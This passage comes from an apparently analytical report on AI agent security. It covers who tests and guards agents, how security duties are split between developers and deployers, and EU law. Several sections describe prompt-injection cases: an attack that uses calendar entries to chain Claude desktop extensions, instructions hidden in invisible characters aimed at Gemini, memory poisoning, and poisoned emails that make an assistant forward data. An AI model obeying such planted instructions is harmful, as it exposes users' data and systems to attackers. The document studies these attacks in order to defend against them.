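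A sale to OpenAI would matter to Trail of Bits' other clients. The firm says its work includes reviews of "high-stakes products before they ship", and a client that competes with OpenAI might not want to show an unreleased product to an OpenAI subsidiary. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* reports that earlier in 2026 the firm made a set of security plug-ins for Claude Code, a product of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. Some people who were told of the talks worried about gatekeeping, while others welcomed the talks as good for security.

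The independent audits that clients would lose can miss things. Protos also reports that Trail of Bits had audited the cryptocurrency projects Balancer and Bunni Finance, which lost $129 million and $8 million to attackers in 2025.

### Promptfoo under OpenAI

Promptfoo was a small company with many users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) puts its staff at just over 20 and its funding at $23 million. Its open-source tools attack a model or an agent and record which attacks work. They also let programmers compare models, including Anthropic's and Google's, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies trusted Promptfoo's tools.

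OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run agents, once the deal closed. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI also pledged to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence and to support existing customers. Promptfoo's team said it would continue to support several developers' models.

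There seems to be no public evidence yet on whether the tests have shifted in OpenAI's favour. We can still work out where a bias would be hard or easy to introduce.

OpenAI would find it hard to falsify the tool's results, because the tool is open source and deployers can read its code and run it on their own assistants. If the tool recorded OpenAI's failures as passes, some programmer would probably notice. Users who stopped trusting OpenAI could then copy the project and maintain it without the company.

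The choice of attacks leaves much more room for bias. Suppose, for illustration, that model A gives way to 2% of attacks hidden in emails and 10% of attacks hidden in web pages, and that model B does the reverse. If emails make up four fifths of the test, the failure rates are:

A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

If web pages make up four fifths of the tests, A and B swap places. Every result is accurate in both versions, and you couldn't tell from the code which mix is fair. Nobody at OpenAI would need to plan this, because testers who work with OpenAI's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions.

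OpenAI could also see new attacks before its competitors do. If it trained its models on them before Promptfoo published them, those models would have an unfair advantage over Claude and Gemini in tests that used those attacks. A rule against sharing unpublished attacks with the training teams would prevent this, but outsiders would have to trust OpenAI to follow it.

But the purchase could easily make OpenAI's products safer. Promptfoo's staff can ask the people who built the agents how they operate, whereas Aim Security had to work out from outside how Copilot did. Promptfoo's staff can also pass what they find to people who can retrain the model.

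Small deployers could gain too. The company with two hundred staff would probably never hire a tester, but it would get some testing if it built its email assistant on Frontier. If testing showed that three poisoned emails out of two hundred got the assistant to send something out, the company could remove the sending tool that afternoon. OpenAI has little reason to hide a mistake in a customer's permissions, but it might be tempted to describe a weakness in its own model as a permissions mistake.

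Who owns the test matters much more if the company is choosing between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's, or wants to convince a client that the assistant is safe. OpenAI says that reporting built into Frontier will help organisations document their testing and meet growing compliance expectations. A client reading such a report should know that the model's supplier also owns the test.

### The case from CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks

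The developers' new products worried investors in security firms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) said Codex Security could cut into demand for older firms, and share prices in the industry fell on fears of such competition. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, responded that customers need an independent platform. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, another large American security firm, stressed accuracy and proprietary data. Both had shareholders to reassure and would lose business if customers decided that a developer's security was good enough.

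Kurtz was more specific in November, when CrowdStrike announced it was buying Fiddler AI, which monitors agents and explains what they did. He said that if a regulator or the board asks about an agent's actions, "'the model did it' is not an answer". The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) relays both this remark and his description of Fiddler as "the flight recorder for every agent".

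A flight recorder is useful after a crash partly because the airline and the manufacturer, either of which might be at fault, can't edit it. If the email assistant forwards a client's messages, the developer and the deployer may each blame the other, so a record that neither controls would similarly help. A deployer could also keep its own logs of every tool request without hiring a security firm, but it would still need the developer's records for anything that happened inside the hosted service.

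Arora's side of the argument is right that security products must be highly accurate, but not necessarily right about who meets that standard. A tool that suggests possible flaws to a programmer can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, because the programmer checks its suggestions. A monitor that blocks an agent's actions stops legitimate work every time it blocks one by mistake. But specialists' products are often inaccurate too, as Liu's tests of detectors showed.

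Proprietary data is a better argument for specialist security firms with some threats than with others. A firm that monitors millions of office computers has records of real break-ins that a model developer can't buy or generate, and these should help it recognise the next one. With prompt injection, the developer of a hosted model may well have the advantage, since it handles requests from all its customers.

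### Do developers profit from the danger?

Anthropic acknowledges that people can misuse frontier models to exploit vulnerabilities, and it offers those models to defenders who want to find the vulnerabilities first. Critics objected to a similar dual role when Microsoft began selling antivirus software for Windows.

Anthropic has a lot of control over both sides of this trade. It vets security teams and gives each one a level of access. To test the levels, it set Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. ETV Bharat reports the results:

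- Without approval, Anthropic's safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt.
- With "Defence Access", four attempts out of 50 succeeded.
- With "Red Team Access", which covers authorised attacks, 34 succeeded, about the same rate as with no safeguards at all.

So Anthropic decides, customer by customer, how good a hacking tool to supply.

The complaint is weaker against AI developers than it was against Microsoft. Microsoft could have repaired Windows, but if Anthropic withdrew Claude, attackers would still have other developers' models. A developer does have some reason to emphasize how well its models hack, because the same demonstration advertises both the model and the security products it sells.

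The developers also give away or subsidise a lot of security help. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for security work, and Exame reports a later promise of $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. These offers help people who couldn't pay. They also probably cost the developers less than the stated sums, and they get the recipients used to one developer's models.

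Customer lock-in is a more practical worry. A company that keeps its agents, test results and compliance records in Frontier would have to move or rebuild all of them to leave OpenAI. Each extra service makes a customer's threat to leave less believable. An open-source Promptfoo helps because the company could take its tests with it, although the records might be harder to move.

In the developers' defence, built-in security protects customers who would never have bought it separately, as Microsoft's Defender does for home users. A company of two hundred people won't compare 33 guardrails before it turns on an email assistant. For that company, the developer's own test, even if somewhat biased, is much better than no test, as long as nobody mistakes it for an independent one.

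Developers also stand to lose customers if their agents leak data. That incentive works only if somebody notices the leak and traces it to the developer, which may never happen with prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for October reports that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October. A public failure, or admitting to one, would now cost the company more, which may strengthen its incentives both to prevent failures and not to disclose them.

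OpenAI has its own security tools but still hires outsiders. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI hired Cathedral Systems to test its infrastructure and planned to quadruple its rewards for researchers who report critical flaws. It also hired Hacktron, a security firm that had already found flaws through the rewards programme, to examine its connections with other companies' services. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's head, Zhang, says the arrangement includes broader access to OpenAI's models. That access is presumably valuable to a firm that uses AI to find flaws, which gives Hacktron a reason besides its fee to stay on good terms with the company it is testing.

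### The security firms' own conflicts

Hacktron is not the only firm that needs a developer's goodwill. Trail of Bits, Semgrep and Socket were among the first firms to receive OpenAI's credits. A firm that wants to use Claude for authorised attacks has to apply to Anthropic, and ETV Bharat reports that applications for Red Team Access take a few weeks. With only Defence Access, the firm would find the model nearly useless for that work. Developers therefore control an important tool of the firms that test them and, increasingly, compete with them. Even if developers never abuse this power, a tester may soften a report because the client could cut the tester off.

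Security firms also gain from alarm. When CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Dreadnode, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, Kurtz said, "Enterprises are deploying AI faster than they can prove it is secure." IBM's penetration tests suggest that he has a point, but CrowdStrike also stands to profit from demand for the testing Dreadnode does.

Dreadnode's new position resembles Promptfoo's. The Vanguard USA reports that Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack strategies against models and agents, and that its findings will feed recommendations into Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for controlling agents. CrowdStrike will find problems, then recommend and sell the remedies. It has less reason than OpenAI to favour one developer's model, so Kurtz can fairly call his platform independent of the developers. But because CrowdStrike also sells Falcon, a buyer might reasonably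 wonder whether its tests will concentrate on problems that Falcon can solve.

Independent testers are becoming scarcer as larger companies buy them. CrowdStrike plans to buy two of them, Fiddler and Dreadnode, for a reported $400 million and $95 million. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes the purchases as additions to the company's Falcon platform, which will also get a switch for halting agents. In the same month, Vanta, whose platform helps companies show that they can be trusted, agreed to buy Pillar Security, which tests and controls agents. CrowdStrike also announced a $43.9 billion deal for the cloud-security firm Zscaler, which would be the largest in the industry's history.

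Experienced security people are also moving to AI developers. In June, *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, announced that its writer had taken a job leading OpenAI's cyber work. Mike Aiello, a former technology chief of the security firm Secureworks, joined him. They may do more good at OpenAI than outside it, but buyers have lost two people who could have judged its products independently.

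Palo Alto Networks is moving the other way, into the developers' business. In November it agreed to buy Applied Compute, whose platform further trains and runs open-weight models, for $4.5 billion. Palo Alto wants to help customers deploy models with security built in. If Palo Alto retrains and hosts a customer's model and also sells the guardrail around it, it will be doing most of the developer's job, and the customer will need someone else to check the result.

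## How can the duties be divided, and where do gaps appear?

A company that runs an AI assistant may buy from a model developer, a cloud company, a guardrail firm and an IT contractor. Each can do its own job well and still leave a gap by assuming that another has covered something, as Anthropic and Irregular did with an internet connection. Cloud companies faced this problem years earlier and responded with the shared responsibility model, a published list of which security duties fall to the supplier and which to the customer.

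### The cloud list

Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* starts with a company that keeps its computers on its own premises and therefore has to secure everything. Some duties move to the supplier as the company rents more:

- If it rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service), it secures whatever it installs on them.
- If it also rents the operating system and tools such as databases (platform as a service), it secures the application it builds with them.
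- If it rents a finished program such as hosted email (software as a service), it mainly decides who can log in and what data goes in.

The customer keeps those last two duties under every arrangement. The supplier can check that a password is correct, but it can't know whether the person typing it still works for the customer.

In 2024, criminals stole from many cloud customers who had not done their share of the security work. SoftwareOne (2026), a reseller of business software, is therefore too generous when it writes that the shared responsibility model works in the cloud because customers understand their share and have built the means to handle it.

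### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake is an American company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. In spring 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts and copied data. The victims included Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the phone company AT&T, from which the criminals copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers.

Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated with Snowflake, concluded that the criminals had used customers' passwords, mostly collected by malware from infected computers, without having to break into Snowflake itself. Some of the passwords had been stolen as far back as 2020 and still worked. The accounts had no second login factor, such as a code from the user's phone, so the password was enough. Mandiant and Snowflake told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

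Under the shared responsibility model, the customers were at fault because they controlled their accounts and could have changed old passwords and turned on the second factor. But Snowflake had chosen to leave the second factor off by default, so each user had to turn it on.

Snowflake changed this within months. In July 2024 it let administrators require a second factor from everyone in their account. From October it made the requirement the default for people using newly created accounts, and it later announced a timetable for ending password-only logins. It presumably did not do this sooner because a sudden change could lock out staff and break programs that log in automatically.

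The duties were clear in this case, but the result was still very bad. Hundreds of security teams each had to notice the same risk and act on it, while Snowflake could reduce it for all of them by changing one setting. A list of who is responsible for each setting is therefore incomplete unless it also shows who chooses the default.

The email assistant also has settings like this. If it comes with permission to email anyone, a company of two hundred people will probably leave that permission on. The company is responsible for the permission, but the supplier chose the default that most customers will keep.

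### Lists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large model developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief names five parties: developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as the shops and websites an agent visits, and users.

Its language is more specific for deployers than for developers. Deployers get tasks such as running agents in sandboxes, limiting their access, watching for odd behaviour and keeping logs. Developers "can anticipate" how people will use their models and collaborate on safeguards, and they have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection. You could check whether a deployer had done its tasks, but it would be hard to show that a developer had failed to collaborate. This difference suits the developers who fund the Forum, but there is also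 an innocent explanation. Sandboxes and access limits are mature techniques, whereas nobody yet knows what a finished defence against prompt injection would look like.

Microsoft adapts its method of dividing cloud security duties to AI by separating a system into three layers: the platform (the AI model and the machines that run it), the application (which connects the model to data and plug-ins), and usage (what people do with the application). Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for securing it. Microsoft says that a company building its own application on Microsoft's hosted models must secure the application and its use, and that a company bringing its own model must secure the model as well.

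Microsoft advises companies to begin with a finished assistant, such as its own Copilot, because this leaves them the least to secure. This is good advice for a company with two hundred staff, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in giving it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, whose members include cloud companies, security vendors and their customers, divides the duties in more detail. Its AI Controls Matrix of July 2025 lists 243 controls and indicates which kinds of party should own each one. It distinguishes between the firm that supplies the model, the firm that combines models and tools into a service, and the firm that makes the application. This is better than telling everyone to cooperate, but a small company may have nobody who can work through them all.

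The table compares the Forum's list with Microsoft's. The last column marks duties that fall to several parties or to nobody.

| Duty | Frontier Model Forum | Microsoft | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model resist planted instructions | Developer | Provider, or the customer if it brings its own model | One party |
| Filtering what goes in and out | Deployer, with classifiers from some developers | Provider of the platform and builder of the application | Several |
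| Limiting data and permissions | Deployer and user | Customer, and whoever builds the application | Several |
| Making an outside tool safe | Tool provider named, but given no task | Application builder inspects traffic with plug-ins | No one, for the tool itself |
| Checking an agent's authority when it reaches another site | Third parties "may be able to" | Not mentioned | No one |
| Teaching users about the risks | Called important, with no party named | Customer | No one in the Forum's list |
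| Choosing safe default settings | Not in any party's role | Provider may offer controls as settings | No one |

Several parties sharing a duty isn't necessarily a problem, unless each does a cheaper job because it expects the others to catch the rest.

The last row shows the Snowflake problem again. Microsoft says a provider may choose to offer security controls as options for the customer. This moves the duty to the customer, who may not know the options exist.

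### Gaps between the parties

The Forum's list is weakest on tools. According to the brief, a compromised tool can run malicious code and feed planted instructions to the model. An agent may also inherit weaknesses from its tools that the model's developer doesn't know about. Yet the brief defines tool providers without assigning them any duties. Some developers keep directories of tools they have vetted, but they also let customers add others. If the company connects the email assistant to a free calendar tool from outside the directory, it has to judge the tool's safety itself, which it probably isn't able to do.

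Memory causes a different problem, because some agents keep notes between tasks and an attacker can plant a false one. Suppose an attacker uses an email to make the assistant record a new bank account for a supplier. The company finds and deletes the email a week later, but the assistant still uses the note for the next invoice. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to work on this kind of attack, known as memory poisoning. But the harness often manages the memory, and the harness may belong to the deployer or another firm. Nobody in the list is responsible for cleaning the memory after an attack.

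It is also unclear who is responsible for actions that nobody authorised. According to SoftwareOne, Microsoft supplies the monitoring, policy enforcement and records for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. The customer configures them, decides what its agents may do, and owns the outcomes of actions taken "under human authority". Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant forward ten messages. The employee authorised the assistant to read and send mail but never asked it to forward these messages. You could argue that this falls under human authority because the company granted the permission, or that it doesn't because a stranger gave the instruction. SoftwareOne calls this division of duties reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled.

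Many small companies also rely on a managed service provider, an outside contractor that runs their computers and accounts. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes clients who tell the contractor "I thought you handled that" after something goes wrong. The software vendor may have secured its platform, and the contractor may have secured the company's accounts, but neither protection helps if an employee pastes a customer's contract into a public chatbot through a personal account. The company hasn't deployed that chatbot, so no one is responsible for the deployer's duties.

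A company can close some of these gaps with a short written agreement that names one party responsible for each duty in the table, including routine ones such as clearing the assistant's memory and reviewing its permissions when an employee changes jobs. The agreement wouldn't ensure that anyone does the work well, but it would reveal unassigned duties before an attacker found them.

### What 272 experts thought

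In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with each of 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The experts scored how responsible each kind of party is for each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). General-purpose developers, the firms that train models such as GPT and Claude, had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also had medians of 4 or 5 on most risks. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it had medians of 2 or 3 on most, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable.

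Security vulnerabilities in AI systems were one of the 24 risks, and 103 of the experts listed them as an area of expertise. The panel again leaned towards assigning responsibility to the developer. One expert who disagreed described the consensus as holding model developers "primarily responsible", the highest rating on the scale.

That expert called this view "wrong-headed" because "no system is expected to secure itself". The expert argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole system and not in the model, so whoever deploys the system has to manage its security. By this argument, a developer that runs its model as a service is also responsible, but as a deployer.

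The objection is partly right, because the harm does depend on the surrounding system. A model with no tools and no access to private data can't forward anyone's email. But the assistant forwards the messages because the model followed a stranger's instruction, and only the developer can retrain a closed model. Calling the developer a deployer when it hosts the model also changes little in practice, because the same firm would still have to train the email assistant's model.

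Another expert, writing about privacy from experience on the deployer's side, argued that "responsibility should track control over exposure". The deployer picks the suppliers, sets the access rules, and decides what data to send and how long to keep it. On this view, model and infrastructure suppliers have a secondary duty that includes providing safe defaults. This approach is close to the lesson from Snowflake, and it fits a data leak better than a single score for all of AI security does.

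The scores are also a weaker guide to dividing the work than they seem. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, explains that responsibility combined whether a party ought to lead, whether it has the skill and resources, and whether it contributes to the harm. A developer could score highly because it is the most capable, even if an expert thought another party had the stronger obligation. Experts could also give several parties a 5 for the same risk, and they weren't asked which defences work.

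The panel's makeup also matters a little, because few of the experts would have been assigning the work to their own employer. Of those whose type of employer is known, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the results. Banks deploy AI built by others, so a finding that developers are mainly responsible suits the bank's interests.

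Saeri and colleagues note that when responsibility is shared widely, several parties can each add a safeguard, so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. But sharing can also create an "accountability sink", in which everyone is partly responsible and nobody acts. They want developers and governments to keep the main responsibility, with other parties adding further protection.

### Layers that fail together

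A second safeguard adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. An invented example shows what this means for a company choosing a filter. Suppose attackers send 10,000 malicious emails to companies that use the same assistant. The model resists 98% of them, which leaves 200 that work. The companies also have a filter that catches 90% of malicious emails in general. The number that get through both is:

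10,000 × 2% × f

Here f is the share of the 200 dangerous emails that the filter misses. If the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's, f is 10% and 20 emails get through. If the filter misses every email that fools the model, f is 100% and all 200 get through. Both cases are consistent with the filter's 90% detection rate, because it misses 1,000 of the 10,000 emails, and those could include all 200.

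A filter that catches more malicious emails can still let more successful attacks through. Suppose a rival product catches 99% of malicious emails and misses 100. If all 100 also fool the model, five times as many attacks get through as with the weaker filter, whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's. A buyer who compared only the advertised catch rates would choose the wrong product.

A company comparing filters would therefore want to know f, but sellers rarely have a reason to publish it because it depends on the customer's model. The company can estimate f by having a tester collect emails that fool its model and run them through each filter. It would need to repeat the test when either the model or the filter changed, and the estimate would still be optimistic because attackers adapt.

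A third layer could work without reading the emails. The Frontier Model Forum describes what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. One proposed rule is never to give an agent all three. Suppose the company lets the assistant send mail only to colleagues. If 180 of the 200 dangerous emails try to get data sent out and the other 20 only try to slant a summary, this restriction stops the 180 even if the filter missed them all, but it doesn't stop the 20.

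Different parties could add these layers, at very different costs:

| Layer | Who could add it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Developer only, if the model is closed | Research and computing, spread over all customers |
| Filter | Developer, specialist firm, cloud company or deployer | Fees, delay and harmless emails blocked by mistake |
| Rule on recipients | Deployer, or a firm acting on its instructions | Little money, but staff have to send outside mail themselves |

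The recipient rule costs the company the least money, but how much it limits the assistant's usefulness depends on the work. A sales team that writes to clients all day would lose much of what it wanted the assistant for, while an accounts team might lose little.

A developer's second layer can add a lot if it works differently from the first, so ownership matters less than it first seems. For example, Anthropic owns both its model and auto mode, and auto mode appeared to stop the browser attacks that still worked on the model without it, though Anthropic ran the test itself. A filter and a fixed rule from one supplier will probably fail on different emails, while two classifiers from rival suppliers may fail on the same ones.

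Buying the two layers from separate firms still makes them more likely to differ, and makes it less likely that one supplier's bad update or stolen password will disable both. These are good reasons to prefer a second supplier when two products do equally well in tests on the emails that fool the model, but they don't justify skipping the tests.

### Whose flaw is it?

The division of duties matters in practice when an outsider reports a weakness and the developer says somebody else is responsible for it. Two recent disputes depended on what a user could reasonably have prevented.

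In February 2026 LayerX, which sells browser security, published a weakness in Claude's desktop extensions, which are add-ons that let Claude use other programs on a person's computer. LayerX found that an attacker could write instructions in a calendar entry. If the user then asked Claude to check the calendar and take care of what was there, Claude could pass the instructions to a second extension that could run commands. The attacker could take over the computer without the user approving a command.

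Anthropic declined to fix this, saying it fell outside the threats the product was designed to handle. Users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to grant, and the extensions run on users' own machines. This position has some merit, because a person who installs a program that can run any command has accepted a serious risk, and a developer that blocked every dangerous combination would make the product much less useful to programmers.

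LayerX's reply is stronger, at least for ordinary users. Reading a calendar seems harmless, and each permission may be reasonable by itself. The danger is that text from one extension can trigger actions in another, through a connection the user didn't choose and may not know about. Anthropic designed that connection, so the company could require approval whenever outside information leads to a command. LayerX benefits from publicity about flaws like this one, but that doesn't affect its argument.

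Google had a similar disagreement with FireTail, another security vendor, in September 2025. FireTail reported that Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters, which an attacker could put in an email or a calendar invitation. Google replied that this wasn't a security bug, because an attack would depend on social engineering, or tricking a person. Invisible characters are only one of many ways to hide an instruction, so removing them wouldn't solve prompt injection.

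But users can hardly guard against text they cannot see. FireTail said the same trick did not work on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, which suggests that a developer could prevent it with reasonable effort. A company that builds its own assistant on Gemini could also strip out the hidden characters before the model reads an email. A company that uses Gemini inside Google's own mail service has much less control over what the model receives, so in that case Google is leaving the job to someone with few ways of doing it.

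## Who does the law hold responsible?

Anthropic and Google each decided that a weakness reported by an outsider was not theirs to fix. A court or regulator could decide otherwise after someone had lost money or data. European law gives different security duties to the companies behind an AI system, but few of those duties apply to an ordinary email assistant. The United States relies more on audits and promises. In both places, the contract between two companies strongly affects which of them pays.

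### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It can often do this by making whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for the damage. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, and to skip the rest.

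*Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, uses disputed cash machine withdrawals to show what happens when the party responsible for security doesn't bear the losses. An American bank had to refund the customer unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

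For some AI flaws, it is clear who could most easily prevent the harm. If a hosted service shares its cache between customers, only the operator can separate their data. If an email assistant has access to a payroll folder it doesn't need, the deployer can remove that access in a few minutes. A guardrail firm that releases a filter that blocks everything could have tested it on a few customers first.

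Prompt injection is harder because the developer and the deployer can each prevent part of the damage. Suppose planted emails would cost each customer €10,000 a year if nobody did anything. Better training would cost the developer €100 per customer and prevent 90% of the loss. A rule that the assistant may write only to colleagues would cost the customer €400 in inconvenience and prevent 90% of whatever loss is left.

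| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Developer only | €100 | €1,000 | €1,100 |
| Customer only | €400 | €1,000 | €1,400 |
| Both | €500 | €100 | €600 |

The cheapest result needs both precautions, so it is a mistake to make one party pay for every leak. If the developer always paid, the customer would have no reason to put up with the inconvenience, and the total would be €1,100. If the customer always paid, the developer might not bother with the training, and the total would then be €1,400. Customers could in theory pay the developer for better training, but thousands of small companies would struggle to organise that, and few of them can tell how well a model resists attack.

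A court can get closer to €600 by asking whether each party took the precautions worth their cost, which is roughly how negligence law works. A judge could probably decide whether a company should have restricted who its assistant could send things to. Deciding whether a developer had trained its model enough would be much harder, because there is no complete defence to compare the training with.

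### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. Under the Act, a model developer is the "provider" of its model, and a company that builds its own assistant can be both the provider and the deployer of that system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than these roles suggest.

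Article 15 is the Act's main rule on the security of finished systems, but it covers only "high-risk" ones. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses, which include education, the courts and recruitment. An assistant that summarises email is not normally high-risk.

*Article 15*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the system needs measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A planted instruction fits that description reasonably well. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Article's list of attacks is a poor fit for agents because it focuses on tampering at particular points. An attacker who has hijacked an agent may direct it through a series of steps that each look harmless.

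The system's provider has this duty even if it rents the model and can't retrain it. The Article requires an "appropriate" level of security, which is also vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of putting the rule into practice, given current knowledge of machine learning, and is intended to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

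Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about this because deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, and may have more control over it than anyone else. Calabresi's principle supports their complaint, because cutting permissions is one of the cheapest precautions available and the Act requires little of the company best placed to do it.

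The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. A company therefore has some reason to launch early, although an agent that its maker keeps updating may not stay exempt for long.

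The Act also does little to separate those who build AI systems from those who check them. Providers can assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. For systems inside regulated products, the amending law confirms that manufacturers may rely on agreed technical standards instead of an outside assessor where the product rules allow it.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens in any of three ways:

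- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the company with two hundred staff bought the email assistant to summarise email, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company will probably have to make the assistant comply with Article 15 once the high-risk rules apply.

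The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but the July 2026 amendments require it to give the new provider more specific help. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. This helps a deployer, which would otherwise have to secure a system it can't inspect.

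However, the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will presumably do so, but draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 may limit how much this helps them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the guidelines, a provider that wants to keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class must exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

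Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company whose model, tool or service goes into it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. These suppliers would include guardrail firms and model developers. The exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses appears in a different paragraph, so a developer that knowingly supplies a high-risk system may still need the agreement.

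Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The exemption is understandable, because volunteers can't negotiate with everyone who downloads their code. But it would also cover a free gateway such as LiteLLM, through which criminals stole passwords in March 2026. The company that builds the high-risk system has to check such tools without the help that other suppliers must promise.

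The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking these rules on cooperation and written agreements. The fines are in the Act's middle tier, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Duties on the most capable models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* lists duties to assess and reduce risks across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers must also test their models against attacks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

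Much of this concerns theft of the model and dangerous uses of it. The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* mentions leaks, theft and "circumvention of safety measures", which plainly covers jailbreaks. It is less clear that a planted email counts. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, names four risks that they must always assess: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. The theft of ten emails from one company would not be a systemic risk, but a weakness that let strangers control every assistant built on a popular model might be, because the Act's definition includes harm that spreads through the supply chain.

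The Code also gives independent outside evaluators an important part in assessing these models, which brings it closer to separation of duties than the self-assessment allowed under Article 15. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that periodic evaluations are a poor way to catch misuse that develops over a long period.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the Act has no clear place for the "harness assembler", whoever builds the software around a model. Under 2025 Commission guidance, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the computing power used in the original training, and building a harness uses none. Other duties may not start either if the assembler keeps the system for internal use and never places it on the market.

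That argument concerns who should measure how dangerous an AI system is as a hacking tool, and it is strongest for a harness built only for testing. A company that sets up an email assistant for its staff is easier to classify, because it has put a system into service and is probably that system's provider. Being a provider brings few security duties, though, unless the assistant is high-risk. For most office agents, the narrow scope of Article 15 therefore matters more than the missing role.

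The regulator that supervises an agent can also depend on who built it. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. An assistant sold by OpenAI could therefore have a different regulator from a similar one that a European company built on OpenAI's model.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

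The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives 11 December 2027 as the law's general start date, but the duty to report security incidents began on 11 September 2026.

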